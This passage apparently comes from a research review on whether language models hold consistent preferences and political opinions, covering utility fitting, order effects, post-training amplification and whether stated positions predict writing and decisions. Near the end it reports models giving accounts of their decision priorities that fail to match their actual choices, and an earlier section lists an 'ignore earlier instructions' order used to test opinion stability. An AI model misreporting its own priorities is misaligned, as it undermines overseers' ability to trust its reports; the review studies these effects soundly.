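Another way to test whether a model's answers fit together is to have it choose between pairs of outcomes and check whether its choices form a ranking. A ranking requires transitive choices, so a model that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. If it prefers C to A instead, its choices form a cycle. Three outcomes make three pairs, which allow eight possible patterns of choice, and two of these are cycles. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

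Because a model's choices can vary between runs, researchers need a version of this idea that allows for chance. The Thurstonian model treats the utility of each outcome, or how much the chooser values it, as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The outcome with the higher draw wins, so

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

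where $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose a fall in global poverty has a mean utility of 1, a national carbon tax has 0.5, and the gift of a kayak has 0. If each has a variance of 0.5, the square root of the sum of any two variances is 1. The formula predicts that the chooser prefers lower poverty to the tax 69% of the time, the tax to the kayak 69% of the time, and lower poverty to the kayak 84% of the time. Now suppose the first two preferences stay the same, but the chooser picks the kayak over lower poverty 60% of the time. No means and variances could reproduce all three preferences, because the formula always predicts that the chooser picks the outcome with the higher mean more than half the time.

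Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted a utility model to the choices of 23 language models among 500 outcomes. They described two states of the world in each prompt and asked the model which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Larger models made more decisive choices, and the fitted utilities predicted their remaining choices more accurately. Cycles, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, were rarer in larger models and fell below 1% in the largest. The utility that larger models assigned to a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

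The basic result has held up in newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven of them, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting, and 92.1% of those between political policies.

### Objections about framing and order

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the ranking depends on phrasing by changing the language, punctuation, question wording, option labels and surrounding text. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly, so the ranking is not specific to one prompt. But they ran these checks only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and the framing changes were mild, such as asking which option the model would "select" instead of "prefer". A correlation over hundreds of outcomes can also stay high even when many close choices reverse.

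A model's choice can also depend on the order of the options. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked "A" in both orders, whichever option that was. It took the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the amount was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always picking "A" as the model's way of expressing indifference when it has to choose. In support, they show that utilities fit the model's choices much better when those choices are averaged over both orders.

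A bias toward the letter "A" would produce the same results. It would determine the answer when the choice is close, but not when the model has a strong preference, and it would cancel out in the average. GPT-4o might then slightly prefer the car to $3,000 even though the averaged data showed a tie, so the results can't be used to distinguish a slight preference from indifference.

### Rankings of moral values

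Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested transitivity without averaging first. Each question described violations of two moral principles and asked which was morally worse. There were seven principles, including physical care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity, and each set of questions covered all 21 pairs. Five models answered six sets, ranging from the most to the least severe violations, with each set in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices. The researchers took the choices from the probabilities of the labels "1" and "2".

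In 36 of the 60 sets (60%), the majority choices fitted a single ranking. Random choices among seven principles would do so only about 0.24% of the time. But the model chose in line with one ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only 8 sets, 6 of which came from GPT-5.2.

The rankings also depended heavily on the order of the two situations. Reversing it changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. That count includes even a swap between two neighbouring principles, but some changes were much larger. In one set, Grok ranked violations of physical care as the worst of the seven, and after the reversal it ranked them second from last. If the pairs always listed the principles in the same sequence, a preference for one position could create a ranking by itself.

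When Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models produced a clear ranking, and the four rankings were nearly identical, with physical care first and loyalty last. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from their individual sets. The averages therefore showed a general tendency but not how often the models departed from it. That tendency may reflect the severity of the violations rather than the principles themselves, because people had rated the physical care violations as more severe than the loyalty violations in every set. The models also answered without reasoning first, and reasoning might have changed the results.

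Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, suggest that cycles may instead arise because a model switches between several rankings, each consistent in itself. Combining these rankings can create a cycle, just as majority voting can when each voter's ranking is consistent. In their study of seven open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B had to choose which of two people a runaway car should kill. It chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete. Such inconsistencies remained when the prompt and the order stayed fixed.

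A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking. But Chawla and colleagues also asked which of two cities had more people, and cities have only one correct ranking by population. It took about five rankings to describe the answers of the small model OLMo 3 7B on cities, and between two and three to describe its answers on the moral dilemmas. Needing several rankings to describe a model's answers is therefore not good evidence that the model has several value systems. Wasson and colleagues also found that a mixture of rankings could account for only 13 of their 60 sets, fewer than a single ranking could.

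The study by Chawla and colleagues does not refute the Thurstonian results either. Their test assumes that every outcome's utility is equally variable, whereas Mazeika and colleagues estimate a separate variance for each outcome. Separate variances allow some of the patterns that the test counts as violations, but not a true cycle like the one with the athlete. The range of outcomes also matters, because easy choices are unlikely to form cycles. A list that includes both a kayak and a devastating asteroid contains many easy choices, while moral violations of similar severity are harder to rank.

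### Why the format matters

High accuracy within one format shows that a single set of utilities can summarise a model's answers to that kind of question. But those answers may all depend on a feature of the format, such as having to choose between two short descriptions. The test questions share that feature, so they can't reveal its influence. In another format, the model could rank the same outcomes just as consistently but in a different order.

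Some results in *Utility Engineering* itself appear to depend on the question format. When the largest models answered in free text, for example about which painting they would save from a fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. This is well above chance if there are many options, but the forced choices match one another much more closely. The widely quoted finding that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life also depends on the format. It comes from curves fitted to the forced choices, and Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny any such preference if someone asks directly. They treat the forced choices as revealing the model's implicit values, but the denial is also a stated opinion, and the fit of the curves does not show which answer is more representative.

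In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested a change in question format. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a description of a user's preferences and asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. One asked for the most the user would pay for an item. The other presented two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

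A model's answers about the most a user would pay for each of two options should agree with its answer about how much cheaper one must become to be as attractive as the other. If a user would pay up to $200 for room A and $170 for room B, and both cost $150, then B would have to become $30 cheaper to match A. A model that gives those maximum prices but answers "$10 cheaper" has given numbers that no single utility function can reproduce, assuming that a dollar is worth the same to the user whichever room they choose.

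For all six models, Ford and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that one utility function could explain all the answers. Even with the best-fitting utilities, the typical error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments and 19% to 45% for hotels. The researchers also compared direct answers about two offers with the sum of answers that went through a third offer, which tests consistency within one format. Every model disagreed with itself more often between formats than within one:

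| Model | Disagreement within one format | Disagreement between formats |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 83.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.6% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.2% | 87.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.2% | 41.7% |

Most of these disagreements concerned the size of a preference, not its direction. The two formats clearly favoured opposite offers in 2.1% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model. So a change of format may often alter the exact utilities but leave the ranking the same, which is a problem mainly for claims about exchange rates.

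The models in this study were estimating a user's preferences, not stating their own values, and there was no human comparison group. People's statements about what they would pay also vary with framing. A similar test for political values would produce three rankings of the same policies, one each from a model's forced choices, numerical ratings and written recommendations, then check whether the rankings agree. ValueConsistency does part of this by comparing multiple-choice and open-ended answers, but it checks which side a model takes on each question, not how it ranks policies.

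## What do instruction tuning and human feedback do to stated opinions?

Most of the tests described so far compared finished assistants, so they can't show which part of training produced an answer. Post-training can change a stated opinion's direction (which side the model favours), its spread (how the model divides probability among the options) and its stability (whether the answer stays the same after a new prompt or further training). Each can change without the others. If the probability that a model says it supports a carbon tax rises from 55% to 99%, the direction stays the same but the spread almost disappears, and the model might still oppose the tax if the question were worded differently.

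### What each stage of training rewards

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), raises the probability of the replies in a set of examples. If 60% of the examples support a policy and 40% oppose it, the model fits them best by supporting the policy 60% of the time. SFT can therefore change which side a model favors, but in principle the model's answers should be as divided as the examples.

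In training from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Reinforcement learning, often with an algorithm called PPO, then trains the assistant to give answers that score highly, with a penalty that keeps it close to the model it started from. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Both methods train the assistant to favour preferred answers instead of copying the mix of answers in its training data, so they can narrow the range of opinions it states.

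Many developers add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, samples several answers to a prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. None of these objectives requires a model to answer two wordings of a question alike, so any consistency between wordings is a by-product unless the developer includes training examples that teach it.

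### When does the political lean appear?

Early evidence suggested that human feedback influences the opinions models state. Perez and colleagues (2022) tested models on contentious questions written by other language models. According to Santurkar and colleagues, the models in that study that were trained on human feedback often took left-leaning and pro-environmental positions.

Santurkar and colleagues looked for a similar shift with 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew polls. They compared four base models with five tuned ones, from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. Their measure, representativeness, compares a model's answers $D_m$ with those of a group of Americans $D_G$:

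$$R = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W(D_m(q), D_G(q))}{N_q - 1}\right).$$

Here $Q$ is the set of questions, $N_q$ is the number of options and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance. A score of 1 means that the model and the group divide their answers identically.

| Group | OpenAI davinci (base) | OpenAI text-davinci-003 (tuned) | AI21 j1-grande (base) | AI21 j1-grande-v2-beta (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
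| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |

OpenAI's tuned model was further from all three groups than the base model, so it shifted toward liberals only in relative terms. The base model was about equally close to liberals and to very conservative people, while the tuned model was 0.060 closer to liberals. AI21's models shifted the same way by about half as much. On religion, however, OpenAI's tuned models were closest to conservatives.

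The groups whose opinions were closest to those stated by OpenAI's tuned models resembled the raters OpenAI had described in an earlier paper, who were mostly young and college-educated. Santurkar and colleagues warn that the raters for the commercial models may have been different people. The OpenAI models were also separate products, so human feedback may not explain all of the difference between them.

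More recent evidence suggests that much of the models' left lean originates earlier in training. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open models and used two language models to classify the documents. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The ratio was 1.77 to 1 in the main pre-training data of the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 and 6.28 to 1 in the model's instruction-tuning data, although fewer than 3% of the instruction-tuning documents were political.

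Across eight policy issues, the stances in the training data correlated with the models' stances at 0.88. The correlation already appeared in most of the base models and persisted through post-training. A correlation over eight issues can't prove that the training documents caused the models' stances, but it weakens the case that human raters introduced the lean.

The two studies may disagree because multiple-choice tests measure base models badly. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave Pew questions to three newer base models, and each model chose the first option at least 94.9% of the time. Santurkar and colleagues also inferred base models' opinions from the probabilities of the option letters. Some of the apparent shift after human feedback could therefore come from models starting to respond to the content of the questions.

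Reward models can lean left even when their training data contains no political preferences. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of three public reward models on 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. All three scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The researchers then trained new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, using three sizes of base model and four sets of facts. In 11 of the 12 combinations, these models also favoured the left-leaning statements, and larger models usually did so more strongly.

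Fulay and colleagues removed the little political content they found in the facts. They also checked whether false statements and right-leaning ones shared surface features, such as more negations, but this seemed likely to explain the lean in only one of the four sets. The leftward lean was strong on climate, energy and labour unions. Both kinds of reward model preferred right-leaning statements on taxes, and the truth-trained ones also preferred them on the death penalty. The cause remains unclear, and the experiment doesn't show how much of a reward model's lean carries over to the assistant trained with it.

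### How a 60/40 split becomes near-unanimity

OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically gave more than 99% of its probability to one option. For example, it expressed over 99% approval of Joe Biden, which few groups of Democrats would match. Santurkar and colleagues found that its answers resembled the most common answers of liberals and moderates but did not reflect the disagreement within those groups.

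Suppose 60% of a population supports a policy and 40% opposes it. A model that always supports the policy matches the majority but has a representativeness score of 0.6, while a model that supports it 60% of the time scores 1. If a model always gives the majority answer to ten such questions, and people's answers are independent, only 0.6% of the population would agree with it on all ten.

A model that ignores the question and splits its answers evenly would score 0.9, better than the model that always gives the majority answer. This helps to explain why base models scored well in the table above. It also means that a fall in representativeness is poor evidence that a model's stated opinions have changed direction.

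Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive how human feedback can turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. If a share $p$ of raters prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$, the reward model learns a score difference of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the best policy $\pi$ satisfies

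$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, a 60/40 split among raters multiplies the starting odds of the majority answer by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. A model that began undecided would give the majority answer 98% of the time, and one that initially gave the minority answer 90% of the time would give the majority answer 87% of the time.

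In theory, optimal training on human feedback exaggerates the majority opinion among raters, though real training may not reach that optimum. Slocum and colleagues propose separate penalties for reducing the variety of answers and for moving away from the starting model. With the right setting, the model gives each opinion in the same proportion as the raters do, but the method worked best at an intermediate setting because too much variety lowered the quality of the answers. Exaggerating the majority can also be useful. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the dataset Slocum and colleagues used, and researchers think much of that disagreement is random error, which a majority vote removes. This argument doesn't apply when raters disagree because they hold different values.

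Liu and colleagues tested amplification directly by training models on chosen mixtures of opinions. They used Pew questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly answered differently. They wrote 25 variants of each training question and varied one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100%. Every training path began with SFT. If 70% of the examples gave the Democrats' answer and the trained model sided with Democrats on 84% of the questions where it matched either party, the amplification was 14 percentage points.

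| Training path | Average amplification (Llama 3.1 8B, party questions) | Confidence after balanced training (average of three models) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13.8 points | below 0.25 |
| SFT, then DPO | 17.9 points | about 0.7 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 11.4 points | about 0.5 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 0.2 points | over 0.9 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 17.3 points | nearly 0.8 |

SFT followed by DPO and GRPO barely amplified the imbalance between the parties, yet it produced the highest confidence on individual questions, measured as 1 minus the normalised entropy. Both can happen because a model can favour each party on half the questions while putting nearly all its probability on one answer to each.

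The amplification scores are based only on the most likely answer, which exaggerates the effect of SFT. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities, amplification fell on every path and fell most for SFT, as one would expect if SFT mostly copies the mixture.

### Where the variety goes

The choice of training examples can matter as much as the training algorithm. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through its training stages. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The percentages below are relative to the base model's diversity.

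| Version | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | not separated | 93% |

The Think version learned from the reasoning of only two other models, while the Instruct version's examples came from a wider range of sources. Switching off the Think version's reasoning didn't restore the lost variety, so the loss came from training rather than from reasoning itself.

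A drop in the variety of a model's answers doesn't necessarily mean that it states a narrower range of opinions. On PRISM, a collection of prompts about values and contested topics, the Think version's answers lost 78% of their diversity, but answers to the same prompt still tended to contradict one another. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether this reflects a real range of positions or incoherence. The Instruct version's answers contradicted one another less, which suggests that its positions had narrowed too.

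Post-training can narrow a model's default answers and also make other views harder to get by asking. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained three models towards one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism. The trained side soon dominated the models' ordinary answers, including answers on new topics. With more training, the models also became worse at taking the other side when prompted to. Their ability to select that side from two options declined first, and their ability to argue for it in free text declined later.

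The researchers also propose a training method that sets a target mix of perspectives across many prompts, so the model doesn't have to change its position when someone repeats a question. This reduces the conflict between expressing a range of views and answering consistently, because a model that reproduced a divided public's mix of views on every prompt would often contradict itself.

### How long do the first lessons last?

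In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 open questions on 11 topics at successive training checkpoints. GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' positions quickly, and the direction depended on the training examples. On immigration, training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and that probability approached its peak within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. Among the relevant examples, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

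Bhatia and colleagues conclude that later training on two standard preference datasets changed these positions little. That understates some results, since one algorithm raised support for the climate position by 0.27. But they also found a good reason for the smaller changes. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly differed in style or length, and seldom in the position they took. Slocum and colleagues' amplification requires raters to choose between opinions, so it may be weak in ordinary preference training. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs of answers that took opposite sides, DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53, but PPO changed it by no more than 0.02.

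Work on other traits also suggests that they form mostly in the early stages of training. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind reports that pre-training and SFT together seem to produce most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), a small Olmo 2 model's overall score on a test of social stereotypes was similar after SFT (0.591), DPO (0.599) and 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning (0.594).

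An opinion that survives further training may still give way to a prompt. Liu and colleagues examined both kinds of stability in 297 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, with five interventions that pushed a model towards the other party's answers:

- telling the model that other people or researchers give that answer;
- ordering it to ignore earlier instructions and give that answer;
- adding a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts the model's activations towards that party;
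- removing half of the change made by the last training stage;
- training the model further on 40 examples of that party's answers.

The flip rate is the share of answers on the model's preferred side that switched to the other party's answer. The table covers models with two training stages.

| Preference after first stage → at the end | Others' answers | Order | Steering vector | Half of last stage removed | Further training |
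|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral → Democratic | 9% | 39% | 30% | 13% | 29% |
| Democratic → Democratic | 2% | 14% | 8% | 1% | 26% |
| Republican → Democratic | 1% | 2% | 5% | 59% | 37% |
| Neutral → Republican | 2% | 10% | 16% | 11% | 36% |
| Republican → Republican | 0% | 2% | 6% | 0% | 20% |
| Democratic → Republican | 2% | 6% | 23% | 48% | 35% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the first stage largely determines how stable a model's answers are under the first three interventions, which leave its weights unchanged. Among models that ended up Democratic, a direct order flipped 39% of answers if the first stage had left the model neutral and 2% if it had left the model Republican. The pattern is weaker among models that ended up Republican. In that group, the steering vector moved models that had been Democratic after the first stage more than those that had been neutral.

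For the two interventions that change the weights, it mattered more whether the last stage had reversed the original preference. Removing half of that stage flipped 59% of answers in models that had switched from Republican to Democratic, but only 1% in those that had been Democratic throughout. Two models that give the same answers can therefore respond very differently to a later update.

Every path began with SFT, so the experiment can't separate the effect of SFT from the effect of being the first stage. Unlike a paraphrase, the interventions also push the model towards a particular answer. A model that resists an order to change sides might still reverse its answer after a neutral rewording.

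SFT was also the most reliable way to undo a preference. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced set of examples brought all eleven versions of Llama back to equal agreement with the two parties. DPO on balanced examples changed their preferences little.

### Does declining an opinion make it steadier?

Developers often train assistants to avoid taking sides, and many models do avoid it unless a prompt forces them to choose. This makes their unforced answers more uniform, but the answers they give when forced may be no steadier. The training also doesn't always carry over to other question formats. Santurkar and colleagues found that tuned models refused as few as 1% to 2% of multiple-choice questions.

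A single instruction can override a model's balanced default. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro presented several views in 98% of its answers to political opinion questions. When the prompt specified a viewpoint, it presented several views in only 5% of answers and openly took a side in 93%. This shows that training had not removed the model's ability to argue for one side, but it doesn't reveal a hidden opinion.

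Neutral answers can also lean toward one side. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write supportive, opposed and neutral passages on 14 topics in 16 languages. They trained a simple classifier to separate the supportive passages from the opposed ones, then used it to measure where the neutral passages fell between them. That position shifted with the language of the prompt, which explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. The classifier may respond to vocabulary as well as to positions, but the result suggests that neutral text is not a fixed midpoint.

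Dierking and colleagues tried to determine whether models that don't express a view are refusing to or are unable to. When their models failed to take the side they hadn't been trained on, they usually also failed to identify which of two answers expressed it, and refusals explained few of the failures. After a little training on that identification task, the models' success rate at taking either side on request rose from near zero to over 90%, and they mostly kept their default view. The lost view was therefore easy to recover, although the identification prompts closely resembled the prompts that asked for the view.

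Evidence from inside the models is less conclusive. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites research that found directions in a model's activations that represent political perspectives. This doesn't show that the model favours one side, because it needs to represent both to write about politics. Debevc and colleagues raise the possibility that models encode positions they don't express, but their screening of the answers found no sign of this.

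The evidence better supports the view that training a model to decline makes its opinions harder to elicit than the view that it makes them steadier. Liu and colleagues' neutral models were often the easiest to sway, though they were neutral because they agreed with each party about half the time, not because they declined to answer. Suppressing refusals in D'Avenia and Basile's Llama model didn't uncover steady opinions, since irrelevant text still changed its score. Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of one model on the same data, teaching only one to decline political questions, and then forcing both to choose answers under many paraphrases. If learning to decline steadies a model's opinions, the copy that learned to decline should reverse its answers less often.

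## Do stated positions predict what a model writes and does?

A model can give consistent answers to a questionnaire without those answers predicting what it writes or chooses. Suppose a model agreed that the rich should pay more tax, whatever the wording, language or order of the options. Most users would never see that answer, because they ask chatbots for speeches, summaries and advice, and they often specify which side a text should take. The kind of text also matters, since a press release usually argues for something and a report usually weighs both sides. Researchers can therefore find out whether the answers are predictive only by looking at what models write and choose.

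### What models write about political issues

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) built the *IssueBench* test from requests people had sent to chatbots. They searched 1.77 million prompts for ones asking for help with writing about politics, then removed the subject from each to leave a template, such as "write a blog about". They combined 3,916 templates with 212 issues in three framings, neutral ("capitalism"), positive ("capitalism being good") and negative ("capitalism being bad"), to make 2.49 million prompts.

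They ran 1,000 of the templates on ten models, including GPT-4o-mini, Grok-3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Another model sorted the texts into five stances, from "only pro" to "only con", or marked them as refusals. A model counted as having a default stance on an issue if at least half of its texts on that issue fell into one category.

With neutral framing, every model had a default stance on at least 73% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 issues. It was neutral on 69, positive on 67 and negative on 44. Most people would want some of these stances, such as its negative stance on domestic violence. It was also usually neutral about the ethics of abortion. But it wrote mostly positive texts about gender-inclusive language, on which Americans are divided. These tendencies held across many kinds of text, but because the threshold for a default stance was 50%, up to half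 of the requests on an issue could produce a different one.

For 20 of the issues, Röttger and colleagues could compare the texts with the opinions of American volunteers on a voting website. On a scale from −1 (all opposed) to +1 (all in favour), the models' average distance was 0.27 from Democrats and 0.77 from Republicans. This matches the left lean that researchers usually find with questionnaires. However, the models did not take a questionnaire as well, so the study can't show how well their answers would have predicted their texts. In the earlier compass experiments, the majority answer changed on about a third of the statements when models wrote a text instead of choosing an option. A questionnaire may therefore predict a model's overall lean better than its stance on a particular issue.

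Default stances matter most when the user doesn't ask for a side. GPT-4o-mini wrote consistently positive texts on 167 of the 212 issues when the framing was positive, and consistently negative texts on 197 when the framing was negative. The stronger a model's default stance on an issue, the harder it was to make the model write against that stance.

### Six models before the Swedish election

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) translated 77 of the IssueBench templates into Swedish and combined them with 107 policy proposals, 97 of them from voting advice applications. Using three framings, they produced 24,717 prompts per model and collected 148,302 texts from six models shortly before the parliamentary election of September 2026.

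For each model, the table shows the number of proposals on which at least half of its texts were supportive or neutral when the framing was neutral. It also shows the model's average distance from the two largest parties of the traditional left and right blocs, on a scale from 0 (identical positions) to 4 (opposite extremes).

| Model | Supportive | Neutral | Distance from Social Democrats | Distance from Moderates |
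|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 31 | 1.48 | 1.60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 11 | 1.45 | 1.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 43 | 1.49 | 1.58 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 22 | 1.45 | 1.59 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 7 | 77 | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 9 | 1.49 | 1.49 |

Every model was closer to the Social Democrats than to any of the other seven parties, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), describes the models as often ending up towards the middle of Swedish politics.

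As with the compass, a model can land in the middle without taking moderate positions. The researchers scored each party at −2, −1, +1 or +2 on every proposal. A model that wrote only neutral texts would score 0 on every proposal, so its distance from a party would be the average strength of that party's positions, between 1 and 2. It would appear closest to whichever party had the fewest strong positions. GPT, which was neutral on most proposals, was almost equally close to the Center Party and the Social Democrats.

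The models also tended to support whatever proposal they received. No model wrote a majority of opposing texts on any of the 107 proposals, although the list included both adopting the euro and leaving the European Union. The prompts probably contributed to this. Bruinsma and colleagues give, as an example of neutral framing, a request for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already calls for one side.

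Grok's difference from the others is harder to explain this way. On a scale from −2 to +2, its texts averaged −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender and +1.92 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, the conservative side of both issues. The other five models leaned towards both proposals, averaging +0.83 and +0.79 respectively. Grok was also more supportive than the others of deporting dual citizens, imprisoning children and requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants.

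Even so, Grok usually wrote what the prompt asked for. Every model wrote opposing texts at least 97% of the time when the framing was negative, and supportive texts at least 82% of the time when it was positive. The researchers sent each prompt only once, and another model assigned the stance labels, which people have not yet finished checking. The sharp contrasts on gender and migration are therefore better evidence than the small differences in distance from the parties.

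### Do preferred outcomes make a model work harder?

If a model's choices between outcomes reveal something like goals, it might do better work when a preferred outcome is at stake. Zhou and Ackerman tested this using the utilities they had fitted for seven models. They asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese to English. They presented each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won.

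For each comparison, a model did the same task twice, once when promised an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once when promised an outcome from the bottom third. The outcomes included political policies and saving people of different nationalities or religions. Three other models judged which piece was better without seeing the promised outcome. Zhou and Ackerman then made other changes to the prompt to check that the judges could detect a difference in quality.

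| Comparison | Share won by the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea to try hard against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

The 95% interval for the first result was 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average benefit was small at most. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. The plea to try hard improved the models' work, so they weren't already doing their best.

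This result is reassuring about some of the preferences in such rankings. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the experiment, reports that the models valued atheists and Muslims much more than Christians but did not write better when the people they ranked higher stood to benefit. The models did write worse when harmful causes stood to benefit, which shows that the promised outcome could affect quality. Zhou and Ackerman chose these causes without using the models' own rankings, because models had probably learned to oppose them in training.

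The experiment tests only whether a preference affects the quality of an essay. A preference that has no effect on quality could still influence which policy the essay recommends. A model could prefer one beneficiary and still write equally well for all of them, as developers presumably want. The models may also have treated the sponsor's promise as fictional.

### Advice, refusals and medical decisions

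In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute measured models' preferences among entities and then looked at the models' behaviour in other tasks. The models' donation advice and refusals followed these preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. This fits Zhou and Ackerman's result. Recommending where to donate is a choice between recipients, much like the questions that measured the preferences, whereas performing a task well is not.

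A model may still describe its priorities wrongly when it has a decision to make. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, had models decide whether patients were ill, with the option of deferring the decision. In a separate conversation, they asked each model for the probability $p$ of illness. If $c_{FP}$ is the cost of a false alarm, $c_{FN}$ the cost of a missed illness and $c_D$ the cost of deferring, the expected costs are

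$$\text{ill: } (1-p)\,c_{FP}, \qquad \text{not ill: } p\,c_{FN}, \qquad \text{defer: } c_D.$$

A consistent decision-maker picks the option with the lowest expected penalty. Suppose a model gives a 10% probability of illness and answers "not ill". If it assigns a penalty of 1 to a false alarm, 4 to a missed illness and 0.5 to deferring, the expected penalties are 0.9 for "ill", 0.4 for "not ill" and 0.5 for deferring, so "not ill" is the right choice. If it had instead assigned 10 to a missed illness, the expected penalty for "not ill" would be 1.0. It should then have deferred, and its answer would conflict with its stated priorities.

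Yamin and colleagues asked the models to state their costs and estimated the costs that best explained the models' decisions, which economists call revealed preferences. They then counted how often each set of costs implied the decision the model made.

| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs estimated from its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
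| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |

All the models exaggerated how much worse they treated a missed illness than a false alarm. Yamin and colleagues fitted the estimated costs to the same decisions used in the comparison, which gives those costs an advantage over the stated ones. Some models also deferred almost every time, a pattern that is easy to fit. Still, when GPT-5 used minimal reasoning, its stated costs matched fewer than a quarter of its decisions.

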